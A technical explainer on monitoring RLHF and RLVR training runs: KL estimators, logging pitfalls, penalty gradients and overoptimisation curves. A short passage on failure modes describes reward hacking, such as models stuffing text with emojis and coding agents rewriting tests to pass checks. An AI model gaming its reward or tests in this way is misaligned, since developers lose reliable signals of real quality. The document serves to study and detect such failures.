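# Monitoring KL divergence, reward and entropy during RLHF training

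## What RLHF optimises and what a training run reports

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a pretrained language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would probably favour. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training code changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works the same way, except that a program scores the answers instead of a reward model, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer.

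Nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good, so developers train the model to maximise a score that is easier to compute and hope that it tracks quality. If it stops doing so, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. A run produces far more text than anyone can read, so developers rely on a few summary numbers to notice trouble. The mean reward is the average score of the model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy, and entropy measures how varied its output is.

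### One turn of the training loop

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so one can treat the model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy*, written π.

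In each training iteration, the policy writes responses, called *rollouts*, to a batch of prompts. The reward model or checking program gives each rollout a *proxy reward*, the number that training maximises. The *gold reward* is the quality the developers actually want or, in experiments, a stronger judge's score that stands in for it.

A score of 3 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1 but bad where it usually gets 5, so the code subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. The remainder is the *advantage*. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation in an online course, explains that subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing it on average. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. The code logs its statistics, draws new prompts and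 starts again with the changed policy.

### The objective and its ideal solution

With nothing to hold it back, this loop has a bleak end point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or on a handful if several tie. RLHF therefore usually adds a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* (π_ref), a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of RL training. For a prompt x and a response y with proxy reward r(x, y), training tries to maximise

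E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is KL to the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Summing over the tokens of a response gives KL per response, and dividing that by the number of tokens gives KL per token, which is far smaller. Training logs use both. The code estimates KL from samples, which introduces errors. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL.

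This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on a training method derived from this formula, gives the proof, which rewrites the objective for each prompt as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π_opt.

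The ideal policy reweights the reference's probabilities by score. It gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses: A, with reference probability 0.9 and reward 1, and B, with reference probability 0.1 and reward 2. The ideal policy then depends on β as follows.

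| β | Probability of B | KL to the reference (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

If response B's reward is higher than response A's by β, the odds of B over A are multiplied by e, about 2.7. At β = 0.1, a lead of one point multiplies them by about 22,000. The multiplier is the same whether B is better or the reward model has misjudged it, so errors in the reward model have a large effect on the policy when β is small.

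The formula describes the optimal policy. A real network gets only part of the way there in a limited number of updates, so β isn't enough to predict how far a given run will move from the reference model, and practitioners have to measure it.

### Two models for comparison, and two kinds of KL

Training code compares the current policy with two other models: the reference policy and the *old policy*, which is the version of the policy that generated the current batch of rollouts. These two are easy to confuse in logs.

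The old policy matters because the code often makes several updates on one batch, and after the first update the current policy is no longer the one that generated the text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in classic RLHF, accounts for this with the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. PPO clips this ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing a token's probability further in one batch does not improve the objective. For the next batch, the latest policy becomes the old policy, and PPO computes the ratio against it.

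Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, lists two KL metrics, with a warning that they are not the same. `objective/kl` is the KL between the current policy and the reference, while `policy/approxkl_avg` is an approximate KL between consecutive PPO policies. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, from another training library, likewise defines `approx_kl` as the divergence between old and new policies. Approx KL therefore measures how much the policy changes from one step to the next. Because these changes can accumulate, approx KL can stay small and steady throughout a run while KL to the reference grows without limit.

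Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* wrongly describes clipping as a way to keep updates from deviating too far from the "reference policy". The formula beside that sentence has the old policy in the denominator, and clipping does not limit total drift. A ratio far from 1 is still worth attention as a sign of overly drastic updates, and Hugging Face gives 2.0 and 0.1 as examples of values that need explaining.

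### What PPO, GRPO and RLVR put in the log

PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are update rules, while RLVR is a choice of scorer. Either rule can work with either scorer, though PPO is usually paired with a reward model and GRPO with a checking program.

PPO trains a separate value model to predict the reward still to come at each token and uses this prediction as the baseline, so each token gets its own advantage. PPO for RLHF also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before the update, so TRL logs two rewards: "objective/scores", the reward model's output, and "objective/rlhf_reward", the score minus β times KL. According to Hugging Face, the second should keep rising if training works. It can rise because the answers score better or because the policy has moved back towards the reference, and the cause can be identified only by checking the score and KL lines separately.

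GRPO does not use a value model. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the code computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score as a baseline, then usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight responses pass a test, those four get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* notes that this gives one advantage for the entire response, where PPO has one per token. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives the policy no reward signal to learn from. GRPO logs therefore include metrics that PPO doesn't need, such as the spread of rewards and the fraction of samples whose group all received the same reward.

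With a verifiable reward, the reward line also has a different meaning. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) uses a typical checker, a program that extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and gives 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is then the pass rate. A reward model's score has no natural scale, so a rise from 2 to 4 means only that the reward model rates the new answers higher.

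The largest difference is in the KL penalty. The original GRPO puts it in the loss, whereas PPO puts it in the reward, and many recent RLVR recipes omit it. TRL's GRPO trainer sets the KL coefficient β to 0 by default, and Hugging Face justifies this by citing several studies that found the term inessential. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also includes a recipe for the reasoning stage of an R1-style model that keeps a very small penalty, with β = 0.001, compared with a default of 0.05 in the PPO trainer. Whether to drop the penalty is still unsettled. Shah and colleagues, who trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in the RLVR setting, found that KL regularisation can stabilise training when the rollouts come from a badly outdated policy.

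Without the penalty, nothing in the objective limits KL to the reference, and KL serves only as a monitoring metric. Removing the penalty can also remove the metric by accident, because TRL's GRPO trainer logs KL only when the penalty coefficient β is not zero. Anyone who still wants to monitor KL then has to log it separately.

### Why the training loss says little about progress

The loss, which the optimiser minimises, is a misleading measure of progress in reinforcement learning, although a falling loss on held-out data does show improvement in ordinary supervised training. OpenAI's course chapter gives two reasons. The data come from the policy and change with every update, so losses at different steps are computed on different data. The loss also does not measure reward; it is used because its gradient at the current parameters gives the direction of higher expected reward. The chapter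 says, "The loss function means nothing." Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends looking first at the mean reward and at KL to the reference.

In a May 2025 log in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user training a model to suggest settings for database queries reported a loss of 0.0 at every logged step, while the gradient norm stayed between 0.066 and 0.125. A reply explained that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so the advantages in a group add up to zero. With a single update per batch, the probability ratios all equal 1, so the advantages cancel and leave only β times KL in the loss. That is 0.04 × 0.00055, or about 0.00002, which nearly matches the average loss printed at the end. The gradient is not zero because each advantage multiplies the slope of a different response's probability, and these products do not cancel.

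The reply concluded that the model was certainly being trained, and its parameters were changing. But the mean reward showed no clear rise. It began at 1.69, ended at 1.74 and varied between 1.46 and 1.99. The user could not have learned this from the zero loss or the healthy gradients.

### Four ways for a run to go wrong

*Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. In an RLHF example from Hugging Face's FAQ, a model fills its text with exclamation marks or emojis because the reward model scores such text highly. In RLVR the checker is a program, which a coding agent may be able to edit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists test rewriting among the known exploits. According to the paper, hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and lower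 the gold reward.

*Overoptimisation* is the stretch of a run in which further training raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward, whereas reward hacking is a behaviour. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, while an overoptimised model does well on new examples too, but only by a faulty proxy. The chapter illustrates this with a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The second model is also a proxy, built from the same kind of labels, so the experiment may well understate how far the policy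 had strayed from what people want.

*Drift* is movement of the policy away from the reference, in any direction. Training is meant to produce some drift. In the database run, KL to the reference rose from about 0.0004 to 0.0006 nats per token, which is less than 0.15 nats over a response of about 240 tokens, a very small movement. Larger drift can make the model lose fluency or skills, and Shah and colleagues list both among the harms the KL penalty is meant to limit. KL measures total drift only if the reference stays fixed. As the forum reply pointed out, the original GRPO algorithm periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, which resets KL to zero however far the policy has moved since training began.

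*Mode collapse* is the loss of variety in the policy's outputs. A collapsed model asked for a joke a hundred times produces the same one each time, perhaps in slightly different words. Korbak and colleagues cite reports of this kind of degeneration in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. They also argue that it can happen even when the reward is not at fault. If that joke is the best one, a policy that maximises only expected reward will produce no other, and its mean reward will be as high as possible.

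## How KL to the reference is estimated, and how the number misleads

KL to the reference is an average over every response the policy could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different responses of just 20 tokens, far too many to list. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that the set of possible strings is infinite, so the exact value generally can't be computed. How far to trust the sampled estimate in a training log depends on the formula, where the sampled tokens came from and how the code averaged them.

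### From responses to tokens

Since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the log-ratio between policy and reference is a sum over tokens:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the tokens before it. The policy generates a response, then the code runs the same text through the reference and adds up the differences between the two models' log-probabilities. Averaging this total over many responses estimates the KL. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this form far simpler to implement than the full sum, because training code already works with log-probabilities.

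The reference never generates text in this procedure, but it still takes up memory. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web-browsing agents, reports about 27 GB for the frozen copy of a model with 9 billion parameters. A run with no KL penalty would use that memory only to track KL as a metric.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas for turning sampled probabilities into a KL estimate, and training libraries still use his names for them. Let r be the reference's probability for a sampled token or response, divided by the policy's probability for it:

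- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition. It is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true KL, but single values can be negative although the KL itself never is. k2 squares the log-ratio, so every sample gives a value of zero or more. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. On the policy's own samples r averages 1, so the addition makes no difference on average. Because log r is never greater than r − 1, k3 can't be negative.

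Suppose a response is a single token, A or B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.226 nats.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.226 | 0.289 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 1.614 | 0.226 | 0.214 |

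k1 and k3 average to the true value. k2 varies least from sample to sample but comes out 25% too low.

k3's advantage over k1 is much larger when the two distributions nearly coincide, as they do early in a run. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At that rate, k1 needs about 40,000 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true KL, while k3 needs about 200. k2 had the same standard deviation as k3 and a bias of only 0.2%, because its expected value and the KL have the same quadratic approximation when the distributions are close. With a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 overestimated the KL by 25% on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better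 than k2.

That ranking can reverse once the policy has nearly stopped giving responses that the reference gives often. If the policy in the example moves on to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the true KL is 0.459. For response B, r is 40 and k3 is 35.3, so most of k3's average comes from a response that is drawn 1% of the time. The standard deviation of k3 is 3.5, against 0.42 for k1. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no B. In such a batch, k3 averages 0.107, less than a quarter of the true value, while k1 averages 0.501.

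Amini and colleagues found this weakness in a real language model. They trained GPT-2 with direct preference optimisation to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats per response with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varied so much because r was enormous whenever a negative review appeared, since the reference model often wrote such reviews and the trained model hardly ever did. The paper attributes k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r.

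Training libraries usually apply k3 to each token separately. A single token's r tends to stay nearer to 1 than the product over a whole response, so the problem should be milder there, though it can still occur. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* limits log r to between −20 and 8 because its exponential can overflow 16-bit numbers. The limit prevents a crash, but it also understates the divergence on tokens that the policy makes much less likely than the reference does.

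### When the reading is negative

A negative k1 average can result from sampling noise alone. In the original example, A contributes 0.405 and B −1.386, so a batch of ten responses has a negative average if it contains three or more Bs, which happens about 7% of the time. With batches of 100, the average is negative less than once in a thousand batches. Readings that fluctuate around zero early in a run, and become steadier with larger batches, are usually noise.

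Readings that stay below zero point to a bug. k1 averages to the KL only if the tokens came from the distribution that the code scores. If they came from some other distribution s, the average is

KL(s ‖ π_ref) − KL(s ‖ π)

and this is negative whenever s is closer to the reference than to the policy. Larger batches do not help.

**Sampling settings** are a common cause. A temperature above 1 flattens the next-token distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. At temperature 2, the policy's 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. If the code samples at temperature 2 but scores the tokens at temperature 1, k1 averages −0.042. Hugging Face gives the example of top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. Suppose training has spread the policy's probability more widely, so its most probable token has a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.6 under the reference. A sampler that always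 picks that token yields −0.18 every time. The tokens that gained probability would offset this, but the sampler never draws them.

k3 conceals this kind of error. On the temperature-2 samples it averages 0.458, twice the true value, and a positive KL of ordinary size gives nobody a reason to look further. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a documentation page, warns that on tokens from any other source the result stays non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. Logging k1 next to k3 costs almost nothing, since both use the same two log-probabilities, and a lasting gap between their averages is worth investigating.

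**Tokens that the policy did not write** have the same effect. The code pads shorter responses in a batch, and an agent's transcript also contains text returned by search engines or other tools. If the code fails to mask these tokens, their log-ratios enter the average although the policy never sampled them. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) excludes prompt, padding and tool-output tokens from its loss and requires the code to count the end of a response consistently. The end token matters because part of the policy's drift appears there if it has learned to stop earlier or later than the reference.

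**Different numerics** produce a subtler mismatch. Large runs often generate text with a fast inference engine and compute the log-probabilities for the update in separate training code. Rounding differences can give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two programs. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token between them lowers the k1 estimate by 2 nats over a 2,000-token response.

Outdated rollouts also come from a distribution other than the current policy. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response's log-ratio by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The correction is exact on average, but Shah and colleagues warn that such whole-response weights vary widely when responses are long, so the corrected estimate may be too noisy to use.

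Two checks help locate a bug. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are the same model, so k1 should be zero on every token, whatever the sampling settings. If it isn't, the code is scoring the two models differently, for instance at different numerical precision. This check can't detect a sampler that differs from the scored policy, because the log-ratio is zero on any text. The second check can. It stores the probability that the sampler gave each token and compares it with the training code's probability for the same token, before the weights change. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* includes the sampler's log-probabilities in the record of every response, together with the version of the policy that wrote it.

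### Using the whole next-token distribution

k1 and k3 use only the token that the policy happened to draw, although the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The estimator that Amini and colleagues propose uses all of them. The policy writes a response as usual. At each position, the code takes the text so far as given and computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, by summing over the vocabulary. It then adds up these values along the response. Statisticians call this replacement of a random quantity by its conditional average Rao–Blackwellisation.

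In the example with one-token responses, the method returns exactly 0.226 every time. For longer responses, the estimate still varies, because the distributions the code compares depend on the text sampled from the policy. The estimator is unbiased, its variance is never greater than that of k1, and it can't be negative, because every term is a KL. In the film-review experiment, it gave the same 6.76 nats as k1, with a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.16. That roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of responses would.

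According to the paper, the extra work does not change the order of the running time, since generating a token already requires a pass over the vocabulary. Memory can be a harder constraint. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a response of 2,000, one model's full distributions take 1.2 GB at 32-bit precision. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* uses a fused operation for its log-probabilities to avoid building an array of that shape. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, which measures KL to the sampling policy, describes less demanding compromises, such as keeping only the most probable tokens at each position or sampling a few extra tokens.

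Amini and colleagues also used their estimator for the KL penalty in RLHF training, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Reward and KL varied widely across five runs with the k1-style estimate, and much less across five runs with theirs. They then trained 18 models with each method at β between 0.01 and 0.1. Their estimator produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. The evidence comes from GPT-2 and a single task, so it's uncertain how much a large model would gain. The estimator also has the sampler problem. If the text came from a different distribution, the code compares the two models in the wrong contexts, and the result still looks normal because it is never negative.

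### Nats per token and nats per response

A small KL per token adds up over a long response. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 10 nats for a response of 500 tokens and 40 nats for one of 2,000. At 10 nats, the policy typically gives its own response about 22,000 times the probability that the reference gives it. At 40 nats, the factor is around 2 × 10^17.

A change in response length therefore changes the total even if the policy diverges from the reference at the same rate per token. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If responses grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens while KL per token falls from 0.02 to 0.01 nats, KL per response doubles from 10 to 20 nats. The policy then seems to be returning to the reference on one chart and moving away from it on the other, though both charts are correct. KL per response is the quantity in the RLHF objective, while KL per token describes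 the average next-token choice. Neither is easy to interpret without the mean response length.

A per-token average also hides where the divergence occurs. A 500-token response with 0.02 nats at every token has the same average as one that matches the reference everywhere except at ten tokens with 1 nat each. The even spread might be a slight change of style, while the ten tokens might be the ones that determine what the model does next.

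KL "per token" can be averaged in more than one way. The GRPO objective in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) averages k3 over the tokens of each response and then over responses, while Shah and colleagues divide their objective by the number of tokens in the whole batch. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens with a summed KL of 5 nats and another of 1,900 tokens with 19 nats. Averaging within each response first gives 0.03 nats per token, but dividing the batch total by the batch's token count gives 0.012. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* sums over tokens and averages over responses, which gives 12 nats per response.

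If the code normalises the penalty separately from the reward term, this choice also changes the effect of β. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* notes that dividing by token count would make the same β an order of magnitude weaker when a mask limits the penalty to the agent's actions, because actions are short. A β copied from another paper may therefore impose a much weaker or stronger penalty than it did there.

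### The direction of KL and what it ignores

KL depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the version in the RLHF objective, averages over responses sampled from the policy, and most papers call it *reverse KL*. *Forward KL*, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses sampled from the reference. In the example with A and B, reverse KL is 0.226 and forward KL is 0.311. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "forward KL" for the version that Shah and colleagues call reverse. Because papers use the names differently, a log should give the formula.

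Reverse KL, the usual metric, rises steeply when the policy often gives responses that the reference would almost never give. It rises far less when the policy stops giving responses that the reference would give, so it can stay modest despite a severe loss of variety. Suppose the reference chooses evenly among ten ways of answering a question, and the policy keeps only one of them, with the same wording as the reference. Reverse KL is then ln 10, or 2.3 nats per response, the same total as 115 tokens at 0.02 nats each. Forward KL is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to answers that the reference still produces.

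Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. If training adds 50 nats of KL on one prompt in a thousand and leaves the others unchanged, mean KL rises by only 0.05 nats.

KL doesn't measure changes in meaning either. If the reference writes "don't" rather than "do not" 30% of the time and the policy always writes "don't", each occurrence adds 1.2 nats, so five in a response add 6. If the reference gives the answer "no" a 30% chance and the policy makes it certain, that also adds 1.2 nats, even if that one word reverses the advice.

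### A correct reading can come with a wrong gradient

Monitoring requires only the value of the KL, but training with a KL penalty also requires its gradient, which the optimiser uses to adjust the parameters to reduce the KL. An estimator that gives the correct value can still give the wrong gradient.

The policy's parameters affect the KL by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response. Code that puts the estimate in the loss, as GRPO does, treats the sampled responses as fixed, so its gradient includes only the change in the log-ratio. Code that subtracts the estimate from the reward, as PPO does, treats the estimate as a fixed number, so its gradient includes only the change in how often the policy writes each response.

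The two-response example shows how this affects k1 and k3. The third column of the table gives the average pull of the penalty on the log-odds of A, per unit of β. A positive number means the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference, and the correct pull is 0.161. The last column gives what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models with each combination.

| Estimator and place | Average reading | Pull towards the reference | Observed training |
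|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.226 | 0.161 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0.226 | 0 | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.226 | −0.139 | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.226 | 0.300 | stable |

With k1 in the reward, response B earns a bonus because its k1 is negative. The policy then produces B more often, which moves it closer to the reference. With k1 in the loss, the contributions of A and B cancel, so the penalty has no average effect on the updates and only adds noise. Mao and colleagues also caution that differentiating a sampled log-ratio does not generally give the gradient of the KL.

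k3 in the reward goes wrong in a more damaging way. The policy already gives B too rarely, and B carries a penalty of 1.614 against 0.072 for A. The penalty makes B rarer still and drives the policy away from the reference. In the loss, k3 pulls in the right direction but with the wrong strength. Shah and colleagues show that its average gradient there matches that of forward KL at each token, on text that the policy wrote.

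They first confirmed the pattern on a toy model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, where they could compute the true gradient. All the estimators gave the right KL on average, but only k1 in the reward gave the right gradient. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLVR on 7,500 competition math problems. They sampled five responses per problem at temperature 1 and varied β from 0.05 to 1.

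With k1 in the loss, the Llama runs were unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about 0.1. With k3 in the reward, both models partially or completely collapsed at every β. The other two combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable, but k1 in the reward gave higher test scores. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

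Adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss should correct the gradient. In the example, k3's two gradient terms, −0.139 and 0.300, add up to the correct 0.161. Shah and colleagues tested this with Qwen at β = 0.1. Every combination with an unbiased gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. Of these, k1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions.

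The experiments make a good case against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward. The case against k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, is weaker. That setup has a biased gradient, but training was stable, and the experiments do not fully explain why it scored lower. Measurements at several checkpoints showed lower forward KL with k3 in the loss and lower entropy with k1 in the reward, but neither accounted for the difference in scores. The results also do not show that a KL penalty is always worth having. Scores fell as β rose, and in a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, a run with no penalty did best.

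All four combinations give a biased gradient when training uses outdated rollouts. Shah and colleagues tested them by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic game, with three different delays between generating the rollouts and using them. Training stayed stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, so a biased gradient alone does not predict instability. Training was unstable with the other two combinations and without a penalty.

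All four combinations give the same average KL reading for the same policy, so a believable KL curve is no evidence that the penalty works. Comparing short runs at different values of β is more informative, since a working penalty should hold KL lower when β is higher. Checking the configuration also helps, because libraries have separate settings for the estimator and where it is applied. In veRL, for example, using k1 in the reward requires `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`.

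### What a log must state

Two KL values are comparable only if the same definitions lie behind them. A complete description might read:

> This is the k1 estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref), in nats per response. It sums over response tokens, including the end token but excluding the prompt, padding and tool output, and then averages over 512 responses to a fixed set of prompts. The responses have a mean length of 640 tokens and are sampled from the current policy at temperature 1 without top-k. The log-probabilities come from the training code. The reference is the checkpoint before RL and is never replaced.

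The description should include the set of prompts, because the policy may have changed a lot on coding questions and very little on small talk. If the mix of prompts changes between two readings, mean KL can change even if the policy doesn't. The description must also specify the reference and whether the run ever replaces it. For runs with a KL penalty, it should include β, the estimator used in the penalty, and whether the penalty is applied in the reward or the loss, because the estimator on the chart may differ from the one in the objective.

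Mismatched units also cause avoidable mistakes. Some code uses base-2 logarithms, so a KL of 10 nats is reported as 14.4 bits. Per-token values are not directly comparable between models with different tokenisers, because the tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

A complete entry also includes a standard error. In the film-review experiment, k1 still had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats after averaging over 512 prompts, so a difference between 6.7 and 6.8 nats in two such runs is well within the noise.

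## How true quality rises and falls as KL grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure in detail how overoptimisation develops as KL grows, and later work on KL budgets builds on its curves.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring true quality at many points in many runs would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers kept 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimisation. They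 shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

They optimised with PPO and with *best-of-n sampling*. They set PPO's KL penalty coefficient β to 0 in all but one set of runs. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The kept responses follow a different distribution from the reference, so best-of-n also has a KL even though it changes no parameters.

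One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward is this erratic on single prompts, so the curves average over many of them.

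### The KL of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n, in nats per response, with a formula that was already standard:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL between best-of-n sampling and the reference by giving each response a rank u, the fraction of the reference's responses that score no higher. This rank is uniform between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n. The log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n over best-of-n responses, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so sampling 60 times as many responses adds only about 4 nats.

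The derivation assumes that the reference never writes the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula can overstate the KL when responses repeat. If the reference chooses evenly between two responses, best-of-n almost always returns the better one once n is large. The true KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL when the set of possible responses is finite and no two have the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the proof to a wider class of rewards and gives conditions under which the formula is exact.

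The formula for best-of-n's KL is nearly exact if n² times the probability of the reference model's most likely response is far below 1. At n = 1,000, that probability has to be far below one in a million. Most long answers are much less likely than that, but a two-word answer to a riddle may not be. Where the formula overstates the KL, best-of-n achieved its gains with less KL than the published curves show.

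### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of KL. The average gain in gold reward over the starting policy, R, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, a sets the initial rise and b sets the strength of the decline.

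Mroueh's paper explains the square root. If rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average reward by more than σ·√(2·KL). The average reward therefore cannot keep growing faster than in proportion to d, though this limit can fail when rewards have heavier tails.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL of the peak. For RL, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·exp(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

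The following example uses invented coefficients, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for RL.

| KL (nats per response) | d | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 5 | −1.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10 | −12.00 | 0.39 |

Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 0.80. RL peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 0.90, and its gain stays within about 6% of that maximum between 9 and 36 nats. A peak this flat would be hard to locate with noisy measurements of gold reward, but missing it by a few nats would reduce the gain only slightly.

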